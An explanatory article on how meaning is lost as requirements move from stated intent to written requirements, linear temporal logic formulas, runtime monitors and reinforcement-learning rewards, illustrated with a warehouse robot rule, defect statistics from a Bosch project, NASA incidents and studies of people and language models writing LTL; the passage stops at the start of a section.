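# Where intent gets lost when specifications are translated from words to logic, monitors and rewards

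## The chain from a stated wish to a trained system

A specification describes what a system must and must not do. Most specifications begin in ordinary language, because that is how the people who commission the system, build it and work beside it talk to one another. Software that checks or trains the system needs something stricter, so somebody restates the wish in a formal language, which has exact rules for what each expression allows. Often it is restated again as a program or a numerical score, and the meaning can shift each time.

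Take a robot that carries goods around a warehouse, and a manager who gives its builders this instruction:

> When someone enters the aisle, the robot must stop until the aisle is clear.

An engineer who has to build this soon runs into questions that most people would miss. The first is how quickly the robot must stop. A loaded robot at speed cannot halt the instant a foot crosses the line, so the requirement is either impossible to meet or allows a delay that it leaves unstated. It is also unclear whom the aisle must be clear of. If a second worker walks in and the first one then leaves, the aisle is clear of the person who triggered the stop but still has someone in it. If the person never leaves, perhaps the robot should wait forever. Perhaps the manager assumed the aisle would clear, or would want the robot to call for help after ten minutes.

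The missing delay is just a number nobody wrote down. "Clear" is worse because it has two meanings, and the manager could have meant either. The manager may never have thought about the worker who stays put.

### Four translation steps

Intent is what the people with a stake in a system want it to do, whether or not they have said so. The first translation step turns intent into a requirement, a written statement in natural language of what the system must do. People do most of this work. Customers, operators and engineers talk, and somebody writes down the result. NASA's software engineering handbook tells project managers to keep checking with customers and stakeholders throughout development that the requirements still match their intent. In one of its examples, a customer has to explain that "real-time" means updates within milliseconds, not seconds.

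The second step turns the requirement into a logical formula. This used to be a job for specialists, and often still is. Some tools make it easier by restricting the English. FRET, an open-source requirements tool from NASA, translates requirements into logic automatically, but a person must first rewrite them in a fixed order of fields. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) lists these as scope, condition, component, the word "shall", timing and response. Scope, condition and timing are optional, so a writer can still leave out the timing, as the manager did. But an empty timing field is probably harder to overlook than a phrase missing from a sentence.

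Language models can skip the restricted English and translate free text directly, which researchers call autoformalization. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six general-purpose models each translate 15 requirements from real specification documents five times, for a total of 450 formulas.

The chain forks after the formula. One branch, the third step, leads to a monitor, which is a program that checks a run of the system as it happens and reports whether the run violates the formula. A monitor does not steer the system, so another component or a human operator has to act on the report.

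Software usually generates the monitor. *Monitoring ROS2* (Perez, Mavridou and colleagues, 2022) describes the complete process for robots. FRET produces the formula, a tool named Ogma converts it into a monitor description, and a compiler turns that into C code that runs on the robot. In the paper's example, if a drone's motor draws too much current for 10 seconds while the wind is strong, the current must drop back within 10 seconds.

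People still supply one piece by hand, a file that links each variable in the formula to the data stream that carries its value. This file is part of grounding, the rule for deciding from sensor or program data whether a basic fact in a formula is true. For the warehouse robot, grounding determines which camera images or floor-sensor readings count as "someone is in the aisle".

Meaning can be lost even on this careful route. The drone requirement is given in seconds, but the FRET condition counts time steps, and the generated program re-runs its monitors whenever a new message arrives on any input. So ten steps last ten seconds only if messages arrive once a second.

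The other branch, the fourth step, leads to a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each move the system makes from one state of the world to the next. A reinforcement-learning system learns by trial and error to choose actions that maximise its expected total reward, usually the sum of γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at time t and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The reward function thus shapes the system's behaviour, whereas a monitor only reports on it.

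*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual way to turn a formula into a reward. Software first converts the formula into an automaton, a device with a limited number of states that tracks how far a run has got towards satisfying the formula. The designers run the automaton alongside the environment and attach rewards to its transitions, so that a high total roughly corresponds to satisfying the formula. Then they apply a standard learning algorithm. They start from a formula because a demand such as "avoid obstacles and reach the targets in this order" is about a whole run, and people find it unnatural to break it up into rewards for single moves. They can also test the trained system against the formula.

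A reward machine is an automaton with rewards on its transitions, and language models now write these directly from a task description, as in *ARM-FM* (2025). In *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026), a language model drafts both the automaton and the list of basic facts it depends on, and a second model that can read images decides which of those facts hold at each moment. In the newest systems, then, models handle both the translation and the grounding, and a reviewer could read the automaton instead of a formula.

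### Enough temporal logic to read a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking computer programs, is a formal language for statements about traces. A trace records which basic facts were true at each moment of a run. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people misread LTL, and many of their questions used a panel of coloured lights. The table uses the same panel, where {R} is a moment when only the red light is on, {B} a moment when only the blue light is on, and {} a moment when both are off. Each trace has four states, and the fourth repeats forever.

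| Formula | Requirement | Satisfies it | Violates it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| always red: G(red) | red is on in every state | {R} {R,B} {R} {R} | {R} {R} {} {R} |
| eventually blue: F(blue) | blue is on in at least one state | {R} {R} {B} {} | {R} {R} {R} {} |
| next blue: X(blue) | blue is on in the second state | {R} {B} {R} {} | {B} {R} {B} {B} |
| red until blue, strong: red U blue | blue comes on at some point, and red is on in every state before that | {R} {R} {B} {} | {R} {R} {R} {R} |
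| red until blue, weak: red W blue | as above, or blue never comes on and red stays on forever | {R} {R} {R} {R} | {R} {} {B} {B} |

The strong and weak versions of until differ only on traces where the awaited event never happens. A trace satisfies the strong version, A U B, if there is some number k such that B holds once the first k states are removed, and A holds at every earlier point. *Events in Property Patterns* defines the weak version, A W B, as G(A) or (A U B).

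Everyday English is a poor guide to some of this. "Red until blue" does not require red to go off when blue comes on, so {R} {R} {R,B} {R} satisfies it. If blue is on in the very first state, red need never have been on at all. And "eventually" includes the present moment, where an English speaker would probably hear "later". (Newcomb and Ochoa's plain-word gloss of the operator speaks of a "future state", which leaves that point open.)

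Operators also nest. X(F(red)) means red is on at some point after the first state. G(red → F(blue)) means whenever red is on, blue is on then or later. Requirements that begin with "when" or "whenever" tend to take roughly this shape.

LTL can specify the order of events but not the time between them. To write "within two seconds", engineers use related logics such as signal temporal logic (STL), which handles measured quantities and time intervals.

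### How meaning changes

A translation is faithful if it allows and forbids the same behaviour as its source. A weakened translation allows behaviour that the source forbids, and a strengthened one forbids behaviour that the source allows. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, draw the same distinction by comparing the set of behaviours the user intends with the set the formula admits. Sometimes each set contains behaviours that the other lacks, and the translation is then too loose in one place and too strict in another.

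Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives an example of weakening. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that returns the common elements of two lists. It required only that everything in the result appear in both lists, without repeats, so it allowed a program that always returns an empty list. Expert reviewers had rated that specification "strong". Dai and colleagues illustrate strengthening with the task of finding the last position where a list steps down, or returning −1 if it never does. A formula that always requires a step down rejects the correct answer, −1, for every list in ascending order.

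(The two papers also use "sound" and "complete" in opposite senses. For Lahiri a sound specification rejects no valid behaviour; for Dai and colleagues a sound one admits no unintended behaviour. "Weakened" and "strengthened" avoid the muddle.)

Omission and addition change the content of a specification, by dropping something that was in the source or introducing something that was not. NASA's handbook attributes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander partly to an omission in the software requirements, which did not cover a premature engine shutoff that vibration could cause during landing. *On formalism in specifications* (2016) summarises a 1985 paper in which the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer found an addition in a very careful description of a small text-processing problem. The description included rules about end-of-text characters, which mattered only on certain computers of the day.

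Omitting part of a rule can make it stricter. If the manager had said "stop, unless the person is a technician with an override badge", and the formula lost the "unless" part, the formula would be stricter than the manager's rule. Similarly, a translator who adds an exception makes a rule looser.

The remaining kind is a silent choice, where the source has two meanings and the translator picks one without mentioning the other. Lahiri's example is the request to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. Someone who wants one copy of each number expects [1, 2, 3, 4], and someone who wants every repeated number gone expects [1, 3, 4]. A typical language model writes code for the first reading and doesn't mention the second. Whoever translates "clear" as "nobody is in the aisle" makes the same sort of choice. Silent choices are hard to count as errors because the formula may well be exactly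 what the manager wanted, even though nobody asked which meaning was intended.

### Checking the system, and checking the specification

Engineers distinguish verification, which compares a system with its specification, from validation, which compares it with what the customer intended. NASA's systems engineering handbook phrases the two questions as "Was the end product realized right?" and "Was the right end product realized?" Validating a specification means comparing the specification itself with the customer's intent.

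Methods for the first comparison are plentiful. Lahiri sorts them by how much they cover. Tests cover a finite number of inputs, runtime checks such as monitors cover every run that takes place, and proofs cover all possible inputs. All of them take the specification as given. Greenman and colleagues note that if someone misunderstands the LTL formula they write, the tool still checks or generates the behaviour it describes, wanted or not. Their study grew out of a research talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while briefly introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor an audience with some knowledge of LTL caught it. In the warehouse, a valid proof could show that the robot always waits until the person who entered has left, even while a second worker is still in its path.

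For the other comparison, between a specification and what the user wants, Lahiri writes that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". In software testing, an oracle is whatever supplies the right answer. A programmer can test code against a specification, but has nothing similar to test the specification against. A second expert's formula wouldn't settle the matter, because it would need checking too. Dai and colleagues note that a solver can often prove that two formulas are equivalent, but cannot prove that a formula matches what somebody wants, because only that person knows what that is. Newcomb and Ochoa faced this problem in practice. They wrote their own formula for each requirement in advance, but used these as guides rather than as the only right answers, since free text often has several correct formalizations.

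A precise written requirement can nearly serve as the reference. The aisle sentence cannot, because it leaves open the points in dispute, and Dai and colleagues accordingly take the meaning of an ambiguous text to be whichever reading the user has in mind. Automatic measures of specification quality do not solve this problem, at least where they rely on sample inputs and outputs that somebody has to accept as correct. The step from formula to monitor is easier to check because both are formal, so engineers can in principle prove that they match, apart from the question of grounding.

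The people who hold the intent may not have decided what a specification should allow. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from the formal verification company Galois, reports that when its author asks whether a specification should allow some behaviour, the typical client has not thought about that situation, or about the next one. Lahiri's "user" is also a single person, whereas a warehouse has a manager who wants goods to move and workers who want the robot to stay still while anyone is near. They could give different answers, and logic cannot determine whose answer should count.

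People can often judge a concrete case. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that looks for inputs on which several candidate programs disagree and asks the user whether a particular output is right. A user who wants the shared elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] and rejects [2, 2] has settled that repeats don't count, without reading any logic. The manager could likewise decide whether the robot may move when two people are in the aisle and the one who came in first walks out.

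## From what people want to written requirements

The manager's sentence about the aisle is already a translation of what the manager wants, and some of the meaning is lost before anyone writes a formula. Even if an engineer translates the sentence perfectly, the formula will lack that meaning.

They come about in roughly four ways. People leave a need unstated, as the manager did with the worker who never leaves the aisle. They assume something false about the machine or its surroundings, for instance that the floor sensors still register a person who is standing on a ladder. They write down a wrong value, say a stopping time of two seconds for a robot that needs three when it is loaded. Or they choose words with two readings, such as "clear". (The four overlap. If everybody assumes that the sensors work, nobody states what the robot should do when they fail.)

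No project keeps a full record of its intent, so researchers can't count these losses directly. Instead, they count the times somebody noticed a requirement was wrong, then try to work out why.

### What 588 defect reports contained

The most detailed count of requirements defects comes from one Bosch project, which developed a voltage converter for a mild hybrid vehicle. *Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime* (Langenfeld, Post and Podelski, 2016) analyzes 4.5 years of the project's defect reports. About 50 people worked on the project, and at least 30 of them depended directly on the system requirements, which numbered around 2,000 by the end. The engineers responsible for each technical area reviewed these requirements with a system tester.

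The team filed 588 reports of defects in the system requirements. Of these, 509 came from requirements reviews and 79 from later stages, ranging from the design review to tests in the vehicle. Langenfeld and colleagues sorted all of them by the qualities listed in IEEE 830, an engineering standard for requirements documents. In the table, the review share is the fraction of defects found in requirements reviews. The hours include the time spent repairing the requirement and everything that depended on it, and are available only for the 79 late defects.

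| Kind of defect | Found in review | Found later | Total | Review share | Average repair hours, late defects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incorrect | 175 | 30 | 205 | 85% | 12 |
| Incomplete | 135 | 19 | 154 | 88% | 17 |
| Not modifiable | 72 | 3 | 75 | 96% | 6 |
| Ambiguous | 41 | 7 | 48 | 85% | 11 |
| Not traceable | 35 | 10 | 45 | 78% | 4 |
| Inconsistent | 22 | 9 | 31 | 71% | 29 |
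| Not verifiable | 29 | 0 | 29 | 100% | none |
| Not ranked by importance | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 3 |
| All | 509 | 79 | 588 | 87% | about 14 |

Incorrect and incomplete requirements make up 61% of the problems the reviews found. Some of the other kinds have little to do with intent. A requirement that is hard to modify or trace to its origin makes the document harder to maintain, but it may still describe exactly what the customer wants. Counting only incorrect, incomplete, ambiguous and inconsistent requirements leaves 373 of the 438 problems, or 85%.

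This detection rate is an upper limit, because the total includes only defects that somebody found. If another 100 were still in the document, the overall share would drop from 87% to 74%. Langenfeld and colleagues expected that all the critical defects had been found, because the product had passed thorough testing at Bosch and at the customer and was six months from production. This is reasonable for defects that make the converter malfunction on a test bench. I am less confident about the rest, because some people derived test cases from the requirements, and a test that repeats a mistaken requirement will pass.

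The kinds are also hard to compare. One employee sorted the review reports and another sorted the late reports, so any difference in how they used the categories would look like a difference in what reviewers catch. A consistency check on a sample of 16 reports found 75% agreement. The low share for inconsistencies is based on only 31 reports, and moving three of the nine late ones to another category would raise it from 71% to 79%.

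The repair hours make inconsistencies stand out more clearly. Multiplying the averages by the counts gives roughly 1,080 hours for all the late defects, and the nine inconsistencies account for about a quarter of that. One of them took 86 hours. It involved 16 requirements from different documents, which set interacting conditions on error signals, and it came to light only in system testing. A reviewer could have approved each of the 16 sentences and been right about every one of them taken alone. (Average repair time also rose from about 3 hours for the earliest of the late defects to 23 hours for those found in vehicle tests, though whether late repair costs more in general is a separate question.)

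The project had some advantages that others may lack. It was a new product with the same requirements engineers throughout, which Langenfeld and colleagues think kept inconsistencies rare. Few requirements were unverifiable, and the reviews caught all the unverifiable ones. Langenfeld and colleagues credit the low number to having a test engineer at every review and to writing functional requirements with a later translation into restricted English and temporal logic in mind. Planning for the translation may have improved the prose, but its effect can't be separated from the tester's in this study.

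### Wrong values and forgotten exceptions

Langenfeld and colleagues also sorted the reports by the part of the requirement that was at fault, which they could do for 395 of the 588. The largest group, 86 defects, concerned parameters. The engineers kept most numbers in a database and referred to them by name in the text, so that they could change a value for one version of the converter without rewriting the requirement. In 18 cases someone had forgotten to enter a value. Another 33 values were incorrect. Seven of these were plausible numbers that engineers had entered to run a test before the hardware data arrived, and that nobody later replaced.

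This could easily happen with the robot's stopping time. Somebody needs a number for the first simulation and types in two seconds. The requirement then looks complete, and a reviewer has no particular reason to ask where the number came from.

There were fewer errors in calculations and comparisons, and reviewers found 15 of the 22 (68%), compared with 86% of the parameter defects. In one error they found, the text limited a voltage overshoot to a fixed amount instead of the target voltage plus that amount. All seven they missed were a wrong sign or a wrong comparison symbol, such as < in place of >. Reviewers probably missed these because a sentence with the wrong symbol reads as smoothly as the correct one.

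The seven took 8 hours each to repair on average, and Langenfeld and colleagues call them particularly time-consuming, although this is below the 12 hours for late incorrect requirements in general. Two of the seven took 33 and 18 hours, which leaves the other five averaging less than two hours each. I take this to mean that a sign error is usually quick to fix but occasionally takes much longer, and that reviewers are not especially good at seeing it.

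Wrong values have also caused problems in spaceflight. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* lists 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023, most of them in aerospace, and traces 16% to configurable data. Gemini 5 landed 130 km short in 1965 because its data on the Earth's rotation was wrong. A coefficient with a flipped sign made the space shuttle's main engines underperform on flights in 2001 and 2002. Prokop's categories do not separate values that were wrong in the requirement from values mistyped afterwards, so the 16% is not the share of incidents caused by requirements errors.

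Writers also forget exceptions. In the Bosch project, 65 defects concerned variants of the converter, and in 34 of these the writer had overlooked a special case. For example, one requirement described the cooling fan without noting that some variants have no fan. Reviewers caught all 34, perhaps because an engineer who works on a variant without a fan would notice the omission at once, whereas few people know the correct overshoot formula from memory.

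### Needs nobody stated

Incomplete requirements made up 26% of the Bosch defects. Langenfeld and colleagues contrast this with an analysis by Lauesen and Vinter of two much smaller specifications for a system that locates sources of noise, where about 60% of the defects related to unstated demands. The difference may reflect what people could notice as much as what was missing, because a reviewer can see that a parameter has no value, but nothing on the page marks a need that nobody mentioned.

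Such needs tend to show up when the system interacts with its surroundings, as spacecraft engineers have documented for decades. Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied errors found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo probes. According to a summary by Adrian Colyer, who writes about computer science papers, 87 of the Voyager errors and 122 of the Galileo errors were safety-related, meaning they could have had significant or catastrophic effects.

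Lutz asked "why" three times about each error. The first answer was the fault in the program, the second was the human mistake behind it, and the third was the flaw in the working process that made the mistake likely. In about half of the safety-related faults (52% for Voyager and 47% for Galileo), the function existed but did not meet the requirements. The main human mistake behind these faults was failing to recognise or understand a requirement, and in nearly half of the safety-related errors of that type a requirement was missing altogether. This last proportion applies only to that subset, not to all the errors.

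Faults at the interfaces between components, by contrast, came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers, and much less from misunderstandings within a team. The developers lacked full documentation of how the hardware behaved and filled the gaps with assumptions. *A case history analysis of software error cause-effect relationships* (Nakajo and Kume, 1991) examined about 700 errors in four measuring and control products. Cramer (2022) reports in a review of the paper that two of its four main error patterns also came from misunderstood hardware or software interfaces. A NASA article (2013) describes a review of spacecraft software that traced most of 130 root causes to a poor understanding of a function or interface rather than to coding errors.

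Tracing errors backwards like this can show what kinds of mistake lie behind serious faults, but not how often a missing requirement leads to one, because a gap that never caused trouble produces no report to trace. The third "why" also depends on an analyst's judgement, years later, about what a team should have done differently.

Testing on the ground does not uncover every missing or incomplete requirement. *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2003) compares 326 problem reports from tests of the two Mars Exploration Rovers with 189 highly critical reports from seven spacecraft in flight. In the rover tests, 160 reports led to a change in the flight software, and 35 of those (22%) involved a missing or incomplete requirement. In flight, the figure was 11 out of 44 (25%). The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the test reports covered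 problems of every severity and the flight reports covered only highly critical ones.

During tests, new requirements mostly came from subtle dependencies. In one case, nobody had written down that a component had to wait until a motor completed its first move. In flight, four of the 11 new requirements compensated for failed or worn hardware, such as a solar array that could not deploy properly. The other seven dealt with unusual events. For example, one spacecraft temporarily lost track of its position when a burst of debris blinded it, and engineers added requirements to make it robust against similar events. It seems harsh to call that an omission by the original document's writers.

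Sometimes the software met its requirements but still surprised people. A tester sent commands to a component that was switched off and expected the system to reject them, but the commands ran when the component restarted, as required. Lutz and Mikulski say the tester's expectation was reasonable, and they recommend documenting the behaviour because operators could make the same mistake in flight. The project treated the requirement as correct and the expectation as mistaken, but a report like this could equally mean that the requirement never matched what its users wanted.

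### How much could anyone have written down?

NASA's *Considerations for Software Fault Prevention and Tolerance* (2023), a two-page bulletin based on Prokop's 55 incidents, attributes 40% of the software errors to "absence of code". This often-cited figure includes missing requirements, missing capabilities and an inability to handle unanticipated situations. One example is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing engine shut down too early because the software misinterpreted the signs of a landing.

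The number is less reliable than it looks because the reviewers judged in hindsight whether some additional code could have averted each incident. Almost any accident would look at least a little preventable by that test. Prokop acknowledges this and doubts that people could have written all the missing code into requirements beforehand. In 2007, a group of F-22 fighters lost navigation and communication when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment. Prokop suggests that a realistic test flight might have been a better way to catch the problem than writing a requirement that calculations must allow for the date line.

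Prokop marks nine incidents as "unknown-unknowns", which the project could not reasonably have foreseen. All nine are among the 22 with absent code. In the other 13, or 24% of all 55 incidents, the reviewers thought somebody could have foreseen the problem. This split is rough, because it depends on a judgement that Prokop calls highly subjective. The nine include the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which the software responded to faulty sensor input.

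The review also can't be used to estimate how common missing requirements are, because NASA's teams collected only incidents with bad outcomes and credible documentation, not projects with equally incomplete requirements that flew without trouble. They left the question of root causes to later work. The incidents do show that missing requirements can go unnoticed despite careful engineering and then destroy a spacecraft. It is probably worth running the warehouse robot in a real aisle with people before anyone treats the requirement as finished.

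### Words with two readings

Ambiguity accounts for only 48 of the 588 defects in the Bosch data. Reviewers also found all 85 wording defects, and Langenfeld and colleagues judged most of these to be cosmetic because readers still understood what the writer meant. The exceptions were 12 ambiguous ones. For instance, the word "average" does not specify which samples to average, so two engineers could compute different numbers that both look plausible. Such a defect may stay hidden for a long time, so 48 could be an undercount.

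Writing guides for requirements warn against many habits, but there is little evidence that most of them cause harm. In an earlier survey by Frattini and colleagues, only 11 of the 57 studies that proposed rules for good requirements gave empirical evidence that breaking the rule has consequences. The passive voice is the standard example of such a habit. The phrase "If the settings are changed" leaves out who changes them.

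*On The Impact of Passive Voice Requirements on Domain Modelling* (Femmer, Kučera and Vetro', 2014) reports an experiment with 15 university students. Each student read seven requirements and drew a diagram of each, showing the people and things involved and the relationships between them. Seven students got active sentences and eight got passive ones. The passive group missed 7.88 relationships on average and the active group 4.14, a statistically significant difference. The differences for missing people and things were smaller and not significant. So readers could often work out from context who was acting, but seemed to have more trouble with how things were connected.

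That result held up poorly when Frattini, Fucci and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same data in *A Second Look at the Impact of Passive Voice Requirements*. Their reanalysis accounted for two problems. First, anyone who leaves a thing out of the diagram also leaves out every line that should lead to it, so the two counts are not independent. Second, each person saw only one kind of sentence, so the more skilled readers could have ended up in one group by chance. Passive sentences still seemed to make people miss a few relationships, but the data were also compatible with no effect.

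The same group ran a better experiment in *Applying Bayesian Data Analysis for Causal Inference about Requirements Quality* (2024). 25 people from industry and universities each worked on four requirements: one with no seeded defects, one in the passive voice, one with an ambiguous pronoun, and one with both defects. In the pronoun example, a unit stores data for scientific evaluation and "it" must comply with certain storage principles, where "it" could be the unit or the data.

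The researchers built a statistical model from the results and used it to predict outcomes for each type of sentence. Sentences with an ambiguous pronoun had more wrong connections than clean sentences in 44.6% of the predictions and fewer in 5.2%. For passive sentences, the figures were 11.5% and 10.5%, practically no difference. But passive sentences did somewhat worse on missing connections, with more in 45% of the predictions and fewer in 25%.

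The contrast depends partly on the statistical method, and the data cover only four sentences. Conventional significance tests on the same data also linked the passive to missing people and things, but that effect mostly disappeared in the fuller model. Still, the pronoun result appeared under both methods, and it makes sense because readers can look for information they notice is missing but have no reason to look further when they have unknowingly attached "it" to the wrong noun.

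Frattini and colleagues describe an older experiment on the next step of the chain, in which Kamsties and others had students turn written requirements into more formal specifications. The students resolved between 20% and 37% of the ambiguous pronouns incorrectly. Formalising the requirements did not force them to notice the second reading. If the manager had written "When someone enters the aisle, the robot must stop until it is clear", a translator might well have written a formula about whether the robot is clear of obstacles, and the formula would have looked sensible.

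However, Frattini and colleagues also cite two studies that found ambiguity in general to have a negligible effect on later development. These findings need not conflict with the experiments. People on a working project know the domain, and the experiment gave some evidence, though very uncertain, that domain knowledge protects against wrong connections. They can also ask their colleagues, whereas the participants in the experiment could not consult one another.

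### Asking before translating

A language model that translates a requirement is in much the same position as those participants unless somebody lets it ask questions. If it can ask, it could draft several readings of the requirement and ask the manager about a situation in which they require different behaviour, much as TiCoder does for programs.

Clarifying questions are best suited to words with two readings, because the text itself shows that something is unclear. Even then, a model would have to choose what to ask about. Asking about every passive sentence would use up the manager's patience on something that rarely matters, but the experiments suggest that an unclear "it" is usually worth a question. Frattini and colleagues propose using their experimental method to compare generative models on requirements work. Their design could also test clarifying questions directly, by giving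 a model the same defective sentences with and without permission to ask, and counting the wrong connections it makes.

Unstated needs are harder to catch because the text contains nothing about them to question, so a model would have to get its questions from somewhere else. Lutz and Mikulski found that problem reports from one system can point to requirements at risk in similar future systems, and a model could read thousands of such reports before reading the manager's sentence. It might then ask what the robot should do if a floor sensor stops sending data. The manager may not know, but the technician who installed the sensors might.

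## From written requirements to temporal logic

Suppose the manager has answered every question, and "clear" now means that nobody at all is in the aisle. Someone still has to turn the sentence into a formula. Three basic facts are enough for a first attempt: "enters" is true at any moment when a person steps into the aisle, "stopped" is true while the robot stands still, and "clear" is true while the aisle is empty. Two formulas then suggest themselves, and they differ by one letter:

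- with strong until, G(enters → (stopped U clear))
- with weak until, G(enters → (stopped W clear))

Both versions require the robot to stand still from the moment someone enters until the aisle is empty. The strong version also requires the aisle to become empty at some point. If a person walks in and never leaves, a robot that waits forever satisfies the weak version and violates the strong one, even though it has done what the manager asked. Software that builds controllers from formulas would report that no controller can guarantee the strong version, since the robot cannot make anyone leave. The English word "until" fits both versions, but the weak one is probably closer to what the manager meant.

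Leaving out the G at the front is an equally small mistake but does more damage, because the formula then applies only to the first moment of the run. Hardly anyone will step into the aisle at the instant the robot starts up, so almost every run satisfies the formula, however the robot behaves later. In the table, as before, the fourth state repeats forever.

| What happens | Trace | Strong until | Weak until | Weak until, no "always" |
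| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The person leaves | {clear} {enters, stopped} {stopped} {clear} | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| The person never leaves | {clear} {enters, stopped} {stopped} {stopped} | violated | satisfied | satisfied |
| The robot drives on | {clear} {enters} {} {clear} | violated | violated | satisfied |

(Both complete formulas also leave out the stopping delay, just as the manager's sentence does.)

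### How people write and read the formulas

Greenman and colleagues measured how often people make such slips in four survey rounds between 2020 and 2022. In round 1, 90 students in an applied logic course at a US university wrote translation questions for one another and answered them. The team drew up 15 suspected misconceptions from the wrong answers and kept the most revealing questions for later rounds. Round 2 went to 57 students in the next year's course. Round 3 went to 29 researchers, all of whom had encountered LTL before and 22 of whom worked at least partly in formal methods. In round 4, 11 students thought aloud as they answered, which helped separate misconceptions from careless mistakes.

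The later rounds used three kinds of question. Some gave an English sentence and asked for a formula, as in writing a specification. Some gave a formula and asked for English, as in reviewing one. The rest gave a formula and a trace and asked whether the trace satisfies the formula. Greenman and colleagues added the trace questions because a paraphrase can hide a misunderstanding. Someone can translate "Red U Green" as "red is on until green is on" without showing what they think "until" means.

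People who wrote formulas got 47% wrong in round 2, 28% in round 3 and 47% in round 4. People who read formulas did better, getting 23%, 15% and 24% wrong. The researchers in round 3 had the lowest error rate on both tasks, though their 28% comes from only 58 answers.

Two of the investigators sorted the mistakes into 11 categories. The table adds up their counts for rounds 2 to 4. One answer can fall into several categories. A dash means that the investigators either recorded no such error or did not use the category for that kind of question.

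| Error | Example | Writing (398 answers) | Reading (427) | Judging traces (728) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Always" missing or added | G(x → y) for G(x → G(y)) | 64 | 22 | 4 |
| Other missing constraint | F(x) for (not x) U x | 42 | 7 | 4 |
| Wrong or surplus operator | G(x) U y for x U y | 25 | – | – |
| Another sensible reading of the question | "turns on" taken as a switch from off to on | 19 | – | – |
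| Right condition, wrong moment | "x holds now" for "x holds three states from now" | 17 | 24 | 8 |
| Wrong connective or wrong basic fact | "x and y" for "if x then y" | 17 | – | 1 |
| "Eventually" missing or added | x for F(x) | 13 | 5 | 14 |
| Answer too unclear to sort | | 5 | 1 | – |
| Strong until confused with weak | "x always holds" for "x holds for a finite time" | 2 | 34 | 40 |
| Missing parentheses | x and y → z for (x and y) → z | 2 | – | – |
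| Until taken to switch the earlier fact off | x U y for x U ((not x) and y) | – | 21 | 11 |

The mistakes in writing formulas were mostly omissions. Every writing question had at least one answer that lacked a necessary "always". Experts made mistakes too. When asked for a formula for a red light that is on in exactly one state, four of the researchers wrote one that requires red to be on at some moment and off ever after, which still allows the light to be on in any number of earlier states.

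An extra operator can do as much harm as a missing one. Under G(enters → (G(stopped) U clear)), the warehouse robot can never move again once somebody has walked in, even though the formula looks like a slightly more emphatic version of the strong one.

Reading formulas is less error-prone than writing them, but readers had most trouble with until, the operator on which the aisle sentence depends. Half the students in round 2 and nine of the 11 in round 4 mistook strong until for weak until when they translated formulas into English. A reviewer who did the same would read the strong aisle formula, understand the weak one and approve it. Other readers believed that "x until y" means x stops once y begins. They would expect either aisle formula to require the robot to move again when the aisle is empty. But a robot that never moves again satisfies the weak formula in every run, and the strong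 one too if people always leave.

Some of the 47% error rate reflects ambiguous questions more than student mistakes. In round 2, 18 formulas were correct under another sensible reading of the English, and counting them as right would lower the rate to roughly 41%. The participants also had no tool to show them example runs of their formulas. On the other hand, industrial requirements are usually harder than the sentences they translated, which were short and concerned three lights or the parts of a toy-like locomotive.

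### GPT-4o on spacecraft requirements

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, collected 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems, one that finds the Sun and one that manages thrusters and fuel. Two experts translated each requirement independently, and the team then agreed on a reference formula. GPT-4o, given an instruction but no examples, translated 49 of the 112 correctly (44%). It found 98.5% of the basic facts, so most of its errors were in connecting them.

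In one of the two failures the researchers analyse, the requirement is that in a certain mode the output "will be set" to one of four navigation computations. GPT-4o's formula requires one of those outputs at every moment in the mode. The reference formula uses "eventually", because the system may need time to choose, so by the experts' reading GPT-4o strengthened the requirement. But the reference formula sets no limit on the delay, so a system that takes an hour to choose also satisfies it. The words "will be set" can be read either way, and neither formula is obviously what an engineer would want.

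The other failure concerns "unless". While the system computes angles with two navigation modules, it must use a weighted average of both, unless it switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. In shortened form, the two translations are:

- GPT-4o: G((dual and not single and not GPS) → average)
- reference: G(dual → (average U (single or GPS)))

Ma and colleagues count the GPT-4o version as wrong because it leaves out the until and flattens the structure of the sentence, but the case is less clear than that. Whenever two modules are in use and neither exception applies, both formulas require the average. They differ if the dual computation ends without either exception, because the expert formula then still requires the average. The expert formula also uses strong until, which requires one of the exceptions to happen eventually. A spacecraft that always runs on two modules and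 computes every angle correctly would violate it. "Unless" doesn't normally imply that an exception must happen, so the expert formula has the same defect as the strong version of the aisle rule.

To reduce such errors, Ma and colleagues had the model break each requirement into a tree. The model first identifies the overall scope, such as "always" or "in this mode", then splits the rest into smaller clauses until only basic facts remain. Fixed rules then turn the tree into LTL. This method got 88% right with GPT-4o and 87% with DeepSeek-V3. Asking GPT-4o for the whole tree in one prompt gave only 59%, so the gain seems to depend on working through the requirement in steps.

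The 13 remaining errors came from vague wording. For "as soon as possible", the method produced "eventually" where the experts wanted "in the next state". Engineers corrected all 13 within 10 minutes by editing a diagram of the tree. They presumably already knew from the reference formulas which translations were wrong, and finding the errors is the harder part of a review.

### Exceptions to duties and exceptions to permissions

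Newer models have done better on real requirements. In the 450-formula test by Newcomb and Ochoa, each model saw two worked examples. First-attempt success ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2, with Gemini 3 Pro at 81% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 75%. About two fifths of the wrong formulas were translations of just two of the 15 requirements.

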